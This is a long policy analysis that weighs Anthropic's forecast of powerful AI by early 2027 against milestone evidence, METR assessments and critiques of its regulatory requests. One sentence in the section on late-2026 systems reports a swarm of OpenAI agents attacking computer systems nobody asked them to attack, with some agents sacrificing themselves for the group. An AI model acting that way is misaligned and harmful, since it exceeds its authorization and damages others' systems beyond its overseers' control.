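In the submission, Anthropic explained its forecast only by pointing to current research trajectories. Amodei gives a fuller argument in his essays. He says that models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute, the cost of any given ability falls every year, companies keep spending more, and AI that writes code speeds up work on the next AI. He concludes that if all this continues, AI will overtake people at nearly everything within a few years.

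### Steady improvement

The premise of steady improvement is based on the scaling laws, which Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document. In the DeepSeek essay, he illustrated them with made-up figures. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a proper scale for AI capability. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but going from 20 to 40 percent on a coding test could be a small advance or an enormous one, depending on which tasks the test's designers chose. Amodei could reply that he only needs to know when models pass particular human performances, which people can check one at a time. That is true, but it weakens the forecast, because a trend line can't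 show how far models are from matching a Nobel laureate unless someone knows where the laureate would fall on the chart.

Pretraining loss has stayed useful longer than most tests of AI. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number is the key to understanding progress, and he published the company's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to those figures for METR, an independent organization that measures what AI can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured it only on its own code, and the steeper line covers less than a year, so the exact ratio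 may not last.

This bend makes an early date more likely, but it also casts some doubt on the premise of steady improvement, because a trend that can suddenly steepen can presumably flatten too.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and credited models trained to reason through a problem before answering. So progress has continued partly because developers found new ways to use compute, which the original scaling laws didn't predict.

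### Falling costs and rising spending

Developers keep finding better designs and training methods, so they can train a better model on the same chips each year. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei guessed that these improvements cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in March 2025 would cost about $10 million in November 2026.

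He expects companies to put the savings into a better model, because a smarter one is worth much more. The effects of falling costs and rising spending therefore multiply. If costs fall fourfold and spending triples each year, training is effectively 12 times larger after one year and 144 times larger after two.

But the falling price of existing abilities doesn't prove that next year's will be affordable. The savings come from ideas, and the easy ones may run out, though there is little sign of that so far. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each to train, and many took far fewer. These include models that were the most capable of their time. Anthropic evidently improved its models a great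 deal without enormous training runs, which supports the premise about costs and makes the one about spending look a bit less important.

Spending could also run into physical limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article with company data up to May 2026, says that chip factories or the power grid might hold AI back. For now, the hardware is growing very quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so it more than triples each year. This can't go on for long, since ten years of it would multiply capacity about 140,000 times, but Amodei needs only two or three more years of growth. If powerful AI requires more compute than he expects and the growth ends first, the wait could be much longer than a year or two.

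### AI that helps build AI

Amodei's last premise has gained the most support since he made the forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. The extreme case of this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains the next one with no human help.

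Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic estimates that the share had risen to more than 80 percent by May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in useful work. Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

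People are poor judges of their own productivity, so tests with a fixed goal are better evidence. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

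Choosing what to work on remains the weak point. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. The numbers show that Claude's judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because the test used only moments when the researchers had done badly.

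Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that it makes AI progress much faster, because engineering is only part of the work. Experiments also take compute, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already very good at this.

To test the claim from outside, METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, most of which have clear right answers,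 and it drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Some evidence from the spring pointed the other way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* noted that Claude Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on Anthropic's old trend line, even though the company already had Mythos Preview to help build it. METR's data extend several months later, so both findings may be right. The pace has probably doubled, but one could argue that it has risen to only 1.4 times the old rate.

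### Greenblatt's test of the forecast

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined what would have to happen for the forecast to come true. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent.

The Nobel comparison is hard to test, so Greenblatt asked what powerful AI would be able to take over. He inferred that it could do all or nearly all AI research without people, at least as fast as they had been doing it. It could also do the remote part of scientific research for any one company in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that can be done from home. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50 percent. He also pointed out that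 forecasts made at 50 percent will often be wrong, so one miss shouldn't count too heavily.

To test the forecast before 2027, Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI arriving in March of that year. He based his timeline on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which a comparable system exists by September 2027. In October 2025 he thought real AI was about four months behind the scenario, so developers would have to make 27 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months to reach powerful AI by March 2027.

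| Date | What a March 2027 arrival would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
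| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

Greenblatt expected progress three or four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the table's March 2026, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI completing tasks of nearly a day. He expected the speed-up to reach about two times by early 2027.

Greenblatt's main evidence was METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The trend pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026. He guessed that the figure for real work inside an AI company would be about half that, because METR's tasks are tidier and easier to check.

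He considered several reasons why progress might outpace the trend. AI might speed up AI research, but he calculated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70 percent. A breakthrough might also speed it up, but ones big enough to break a trend seemed to happen about once a decade. Time horizons might start growing faster than exponentially, though they would have to do so almost immediately. He had more sympathy for people who simply distrusted the trend, because AI had gone from being useless at independent software work to being fairly good at it in about 18 months, and another 18 months might be enough for it to master it.

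He thought one to four years might pass between automating engineering and building powerful AI. A model that beats decent engineers may need more than a year to beat the best ones, and a few persistent weaknesses can delay full automation.

### What happened to the milestones

AI passed Greenblatt's trend forecast very early. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours by the beginning of March, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR then found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Halving that, as Greenblatt suggested, gives at least eight hours, or one working day, so AI reached his March 2026 milestone in the spring,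 roughly on time.

The June milestone is harder to judge. Two working weeks is 80 hours, or 160 on METR's scale, and METR didn't have enough long tasks to measure this. The title of METR's November update describes the difficulty: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one striking case in April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But this work can be checked by counting errors, and much engineering has no such simple check.

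Greenblatt's timeline required engineers to be working about five times as fast in September. Anthropic's staff had claimed a fourfold gain in output in March, but he was skeptical. 80,000 Hours lists a post of his whose title says he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold figure were true. METR's later estimate concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole, a tougher standard. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's arithmetic, engineers working ten times as fast would produce that speedup.

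Anthropic's engineers had not necessarily become ten times as fast. AI may also be helping with research decisions, or the arithmetic may be off. But Lifland and his colleagues, who run the AI Futures Project, also calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. The timeline Greenblatt had built for Anthropic required AI to be about four months ahead of the scenario by then. On this one measure, 2026 looked more like that timeline than the one he expected.

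No publicly known AI has reached the December milestone. People at Anthropic still direct and review Claude's work, and Lifland and his colleagues put the replacement of human AI researchers in 2027.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. He also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would often complete software tasks that take people years, provided the results were easy to check. These tasks are far longer than the day-long ones he had forecast five months earlier, although that forecast covered a wider range of work.

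He had also said in advance that if the June milestones were met, he would give powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by early 2027, 25 percent by mid-2028 and 50 percent by the start of 2031. So by his reasoning, even a reader who thinks AI met every milestone through June would still consider the date in Anthropic's announcement unlikely.

The AI Futures Project forecasters now expect much faster progress than that. They all think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. As recently as August, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave automated researchers only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They say METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Their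 model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 percent chance, so they could hardly have ignored the report, though it's a lot to conclude from one estimate with such a wide range.

### Late 2026 systems against the definition

Amodei's definition has six parts, and the best public systems of December 2026 meet some of them much better than others.

| Property | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
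| Intellect | Beats skilled people at some well-defined tasks; not shown in most fields |
| Interfaces | Uses the tools, but not better than the best people |
| Long tasks | Works alone for hours or days, with uneven results |
| Physical tools | Partly met |
| Copies and speed | Fast enough; the number of copies is uncertain |
| Cooperation | Largely met |

AI models have clearly succeeded at programming and research with a fixed goal, as Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up showed. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that they had made similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law.

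However, large gains alone don't meet the definition, which requires AI to surpass a Nobel laureate in most fields. AI is easier to train and test where a computer can check the result, as it can with a program's speed. Few office projects or biology experiments can be checked so easily. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was passing human ability "in domain after domain", which suggests he thought some domains were left.

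Open-ended work is a harder test. Anthropic sorted its staff's programming sessions by difficulty and had a copy of Claude judge which ones clearly succeeded without correction. On problems with no clear specification, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two or three days. The improvement is large, but about one in four open-ended sessions still did not clearly succeed without correction, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires more skill than the most capable humans have.

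The failures are also a problem for the "long tasks" property. The definition requires a system that can work for days or weeks as a smart employee would, and a system doesn't meet that standard if someone has to redo its work. Models released since May are presumably better, but Anthropic's figures cover only programming, and some work in other fields may be much harder to check.

A model that can write and run code can also send commands to robots or laboratory equipment that accept them, though it may not control the machines well. The definition of powerful AI requires the ability to control physical tools but not great dexterity, so a lenient judge might decide that such a model meets this requirement.

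The number of copies depends on hardware, and McCandlish's disclosure allows a rough calculation. A training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If the finished model has a trillion active weights, uses each one for about two operations per word and writes 100 words per second, one copy needs 2 × 10^14 operations per second. The training hardware could then run about 64,000 copies, or 640,000 if the model were a tenth of the size. These sizes are hypothetical, and a company can run copies on far more hardware than it uses for one training run. But smaller training runs make it harder to meet Amodei's definition literally, since he counts the copies that the training hardware could support.

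Cooperation between AI agents is no longer much of an obstacle. The Claude agents that studied how to supervise a stronger model shared their findings with one another as they worked. Amodei describes a grimmer incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

Powerful AI does not yet exist, judging by the public evidence. The main doubt is whether a system can do good work across many fields when nobody has told it exactly what good work looks like.

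### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first period ended in September 2025 at the latest, and the second ended in March 2026.

Greenblatt thought in November 2025 that the 90 percent forecast hadn't come true. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was still only "more than 80 percent", even though its staff had strong reasons to use Claude. Software companies in general were presumably further behind. Amodei's forecast for March 2026 was also inaccurate, though he had said only that it "may" happen.

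He was still far closer than anyone who expected little to change. Claude's share of Anthropic's code went from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months. He was nearly right about the size of the change, but it took more than fourteen months instead of six. If powerful AI took proportionally as long, it would arrive in late 2029 instead of early 2027, the date in the announcement. One forecast is far too little evidence for such a calculation, and the share of code written by AI is an odd measure anyway. Greenblatt notes that AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when employees estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

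Forecasters who expected slower progress than Amodei have erred by predicting too little. Cotra's guess for the end of 2026 looked too low within two months, and Greenblatt roughly doubled a probability estimate after five months. Amodei's record is a reason to add some time to his dates, but not too much, given these underestimates.

### Unreleased models and the January delay

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss since its first Claude model. 机器之心 reports that the charts in his post include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, on the company's general measure of ability. That score doesn't show that the November model is powerful AI, but tests of public models can't rule out that it is.

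Loss figures also can't show whether powerful AI has arrived. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. It calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could hold its loss steady and still make its models much more capable. An outsider could not tell from any number on Kaplan's charts that powerful AI had arrived.

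Anthropic has also begun to slow down. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay of 30 November. Anthropic put off the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the "quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably its models behave as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. His statement was mostly about training, although some press reports described Anthropic as holding back a finished model.

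Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some finished advanced models and limited its own use of another. It adds that Amodei would extend the training delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. The wait is short, but it applies directly to the feedback that Amodei's forecast relies on.

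A model that starts pretraining in January is unlikely to be ready by the end of March, because further training and testing have to follow. To have powerful AI by then, Anthropic will probably have to improve a model it has already pretrained, such as the one from November. Another company might build powerful AI first.

The period in Anthropic's announcement runs to about March 2027, so the forecast isn't wrong yet, but it probably will be. Most of the simple methods that Lifland and his colleagues tried put automated AI researchers between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One version of their full model gives February 2027, but its estimate gets later when they add their beliefs about AI's effect in May 2026. Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI requires more than an automated researcher, and these forecasters are among those who expect it soonest. The submission's wording, that powerful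 AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, looks much more reasonable than it did when Greenblatt criticized the forecast in November 2025.

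## How a policy request can depend on a forecast date

Anthropic put its forecast and its six requests in one document, but some of the requests depend on the forecast much more than others. One way to compare them is to suppose that powerful AI won't exist until 2045 and ask how strong the case for each request would still be.

If removing the forecast date leaves almost no argument for a request, the date was a premise of that argument. If the government should still act but could do so later, the date only made the request urgent. The date may also have determined a project's size or deadline. Other requests don't depend on the date, either because they are worth granting in any case or because Anthropic tied them to evidence that could appear in any year, such as the result of a safety test.

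| Role of the date | Example from the submission | If powerful AI came in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A study of how AI might change the tax base | Little reason to begin now |
| Urgency | Faster security clearances for AI companies' staff | Still useful, but could wait |
| Size or deadline | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Less power, or a slower schedule |
| None, because evidence is the trigger | Required testing, if AI proves to pose critical security risks | Unchanged |
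| None, because the measure is worthwhile anyway | More money to enforce existing chip rules | Largely unchanged |

### Why "could" can be enough

An official doesn't have to believe that powerful AI will come by 2027 to prepare for it, just as a homeowner doesn't have to expect a fire to buy insurance. She should prepare now if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that powerful AI would arrive before she finished preparing if she delayed, *L* is the loss from being unprepared, and *C* is the cost of preparing.

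Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of resources and being unprepared would lose 20. Preparing is then worthwhile if *p*, the chance that powerful AI arrives, is above 5 percent. The slower of the two invented forecasts for March 2025 gave a 20 percent chance of arrival by the end of March 2027, for an expected loss of 4 units. The faster one gave 55 percent, for an expected loss of 11. The official should prepare under either forecast. Even Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 6 percent by early 2027 gives an expected loss of 1.2 units, slightly more than preparing takes.

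| Loss if unprepared (cost = 1) | Chance needed | At 6% | At 20% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 10 | 10% | Wait | Prepare | Prepare |
| 4 | 25% | Wait | Wait | Prepare |
| 1.5 | 67% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

To justify a measure that costs little compared with the harm it prevents, Anthropic needed only its submission's claim that powerful AI "could emerge" by late 2026 or early 2027. The stronger wording in its announcement, "we expect," would change the decision only for a measure that costs between about a fifth and a half of the possible loss.

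The rule's weak point is *L*, because nobody can measure the harm from being unprepared for something that has never existed. Anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can justify almost any measure. With a loss of 10,000, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough to justify acting. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because in practice that idea leads to backlash. The example also assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the official needs a 10 percent chance, and Greenblatt's estimate is no longer high enough.

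A person who expects powerful AI later can have the better reason to start a project at once. Suppose a project takes two years and the harm comes as soon as powerful AI does. A government that starts at the end of March 2025 finishes in March 2027, while one that waits a year finishes in March 2028, so the early start helps only if powerful AI arrives between those dates. The chance of that is about 43 percent under the slower forecast but only about 24 percent under the faster one, because the faster forecast puts most of its probability before March 2027.

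If the project takes five years, starting early helps only if powerful AI arrives between March 2030 and March 2031. Under both forecasts, the probability of that is 2 or 3 percent, below the 5 percent threshold. A near forecast date can weaken the case for slow projects, unless a half-finished project is already useful or the harm comes some years after powerful AI arrives.

### The costs of acting too early

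Preparing has drawbacks besides its financial cost. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic was wary of strict rules in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He mentions the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

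Amodei writes that if a company fixes its list of safety requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. Anthropic had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policy, and a law is harder to rewrite than a company's policy. For these reasons, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

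Frazier's *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. Legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companion apps to remind users that they are using AI, in some cases as often as every hour. Nobody knows whether this works, and people may learn to ignore the reminders. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. These clauses make acting early less risky because a mistake doesn't last as long.

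A sunset clause can't undo the construction of a power plant. If the plant opens years before AI companies need it, someone has to find other customers for the electricity or absorb the loss.

A forecaster can also lose credibility. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded shortly after the company sent its submission, Amodei said AI would match Nobel Prize winners in two, three or maybe four years. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", below the near-certainty on the submission's first page. He said people might spend the next ten years laughing at him if progress stopped.

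If the forecast date passes without powerful AI, officials may dismiss Amodei's later warnings. Suppose an official gave his first warning a 20 percent chance of being right, then gave his next one 4 percent after the date passed. If the possible loss is 20 units, the expected loss falls from 4 units to 0.8, so she stops preparing, even if the second warning has much better evidence behind it.

His forecast about jobs carries the same risk. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. A year later he suggested that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people can do far more of the remaining 10 percent. The first forecast has until May 2030 to come true, and he said only "could", but people who remember the numbers without that qualifier may trust his next warning less.

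The announcement's firmer wording was therefore a bad choice for Anthropic, because it didn't strengthen the case for low-cost measures and it gave critics a forecast they could call wrong in April 2027.

### Keeping options open

Amodei says Anthropic and many other safety advocates had focused on policies that "preserve optionality" (keep future choices open), prepare for a quick response later, or give people a better view of what is coming. His examples are transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on how AI affects jobs. He concedes that these weren't enough, but says they had felt like all that was possible.

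This describes parts of the March 2025 submission well. A government that hires people who can test AI models may still decide to require nothing of the companies that make them. Chip controls fit less well, because they immediately cost chipmakers sales, though they may preserve a lead that the United States couldn't easily regain. The request for fifty gigawatts of power doesn't fit at all, because meeting it requires a commitment to build. Amodei was also looking back fifteen months later, and he gives two explanations that are hard to separate, that early rules would probably have been badly aimed and that few politicians would have passed them anyway.

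By June 2026 he wanted binding rules, and he justified them mainly by what had already happened. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, so he thought it was time to go beyond transparency and make testing mandatory. He did not yet call for harsher measures, writing, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

A request tied to evidence can remain valid after a missed forecast, but someone has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than there was then. Five months later he called the evidence undeniable. He may well have been right, given what Mythos Preview could do, but people can interpret "stronger evidence" about as loosely as "a year or two".

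Anthropic's plan for job losses has a more exact trigger, the unemployment rate. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan offers wage insurance and training subsidies when unemployment is around 5 percent, and expands unemployment insurance at around 10 percent. If unemployment exceeds its historic highs, the plan turns to new taxes and possibly a basic income. None of this requires predicting when powerful AI will arrive. But help could come late, because unemployment rises only after people have lost their jobs, and Congress can then take years to act. Congress could avoid much of this delay by passing the law beforehand with the thresholds written into it.

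### Two easy cases

The submission's requests for better economic statistics are easy to justify under almost any forecast. Anthropic wanted the American Time Use Survey to ask people whether they use AI at work or in their personal lives, for which tasks and with which systems. It wanted the Annual Business Survey to ask companies what kinds of AI they use and what for, and to count language models separately from other AI. The business survey would also record workers' tasks in a format compatible with O*NET, a federal database of occupations, so that economists could better understand which tasks make up the economy.

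These questions would cost little to add, and the answers would be useful even if AI never improved again. The forecast adds some urgency, because an economist in 2029 can't survey the companies of 2025. If the business survey had added the questions in 2026, it would have produced only one round of answers before the end of March 2027. The case for the proposed study of the tax base depends much more on powerful AI. Governments raise a lot of money by taxing wages and would need another source if AI did most paid work, but a study costs so little that even a small chance of this justifies one.

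Anthropic's Economic Index matches people's use of Claude to O*NET occupations, but it covers only Anthropic's customers. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking the government to collect more data, since the government has kinds that Anthropic lacks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* points out that Anthropic's plan for job losses depends on first improving economic measurement. The small request of 2025 would thus help make the large one of 2026 workable, which is a good example of preserving an option.

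Anthropic's request for wider use of AI in government didn't need a forecast, because the models of 2025 could already read and summarize documents. Anthropic suggested looking first at the largest civilian programs, such as tax processing, health care for veterans and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration. If anything, a near date is a reason for agencies not to buy too much at once, because they would soon want something better. It is also a reason to update the purchasing rules early, since these change slowly and would apply to whatever agencies bought later. The AI Action Plan took up this part of the request. In its July 2025 statement, Anthropic welcomed the plan's proposals to update procurement standards and have the White House budget office deal with obstacles to adoption.

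The request covered nearly every kind of federal office work, and that scale is harder to defend if powerful AI isn't expected soon. If it were twenty years away, an agency could try AI on a few tasks, look for mistakes and then expand its use.

### The charge of commercial interest

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in selling to the government. By October 2025 it had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and was offering Claude across the federal government for $1 (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). The $1 price brings in almost no revenue, but it gets officials used to the product.

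A skeptic could also suspect the forecast itself. If powerful AI is two years away, it seems urgent to hold back foreign competitors, supply AI companies with electricity and buy their software. The companies also look more valuable. Anthropic might have wanted these things first and found the early date convenient.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a detailed case of this kind in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), though they examine Amodei's June 2026 essay rather than the submission. They argue that warnings about catastrophe help Anthropic present its safety work to investors as an asset. They say mandatory testing would add little burden for Anthropic, which already tests its models heavily, but would burden startups, universities and open-source developers. They see the company's support for chip controls partly as an attempt to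 repair its relations with the Trump administration. They add that this strategy can backfire, as when the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 and the company had to disable them for customers everywhere.

Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic wanted the government to restrict, made a blunter accusation. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that Anthropic was trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes a statement from a few months later, in which Nvidia said that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

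David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, used the same term in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging startups. By August 2026 Sacks had left that post but still held this view. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports his warning that a federal regulator would resemble the DMV, where Americans wait for driver's licenses. Sacks argued that there would be long queues for model approval, while China accepted no such constraint.

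Amodei's main reply is that the rules Anthropic supports burden companies like Anthropic most. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

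In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to Willison (2026). Under Anthropic's preferred version, the best models would advance more slowly and competitors could still catch up. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes another proposal against the company's interest, under which Anthropic would help pay for the jobs its AI eliminates.

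The dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, followed a similar course. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't sign a letter defending such models from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others, and that critics accused it of protecting its own closed models. In a statement Anthropic published, Amodei replied that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but that this had never been his goal. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

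On one point, the details favor Amodei over the Fudan paper. The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, The Decoder reports. Hardly any university or young startup would meet those conditions. However, Frazier notes that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden, and a startup that grew into a serious rival would eventually have to comply.

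Amodei's reply is less convincing for the March 2025 submission, because nearly all these concessions came later and the submission asked for little that would have burdened Anthropic. But some critics would treat any sacrifice by Anthropic as advertising, and their charge isn't very informative if nothing the company did could count against it.

### Motives and arguments

Even if Anthropic had made every request out of greed, some of them could still be good policy. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* sets Amodei's motives aside and argues that safety rules can become so costly that they protect established companies from competition. This objection is more useful than one about motives because people can check it against the text of a rule. Kahn answers it by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow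 than small restaurants do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules.

A company's motives matter more when officials have to take its word for something, as they partly had to with the forecast. Frazier thinks Amodei's views deserve attention but also some skepticism, since he has "significant skin in the game". An official could account for that by discounting the forecast. If she cuts a 20 percent chance in half, the remaining 10 percent is still twice the 5 percent she needs to justify acting when the possible loss is 20 times the cost.

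She should be just as careful with the company's view of the cost, because other people often pay it. Tighter chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, not Anthropic's, so Anthropic may give that loss too little weight, while Nvidia has an incentive to exaggerate it. The request for wider government use of AI is less of a problem, because she can follow Anthropic's advice and buy the software from one of its competitors.

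## Export controls on chips

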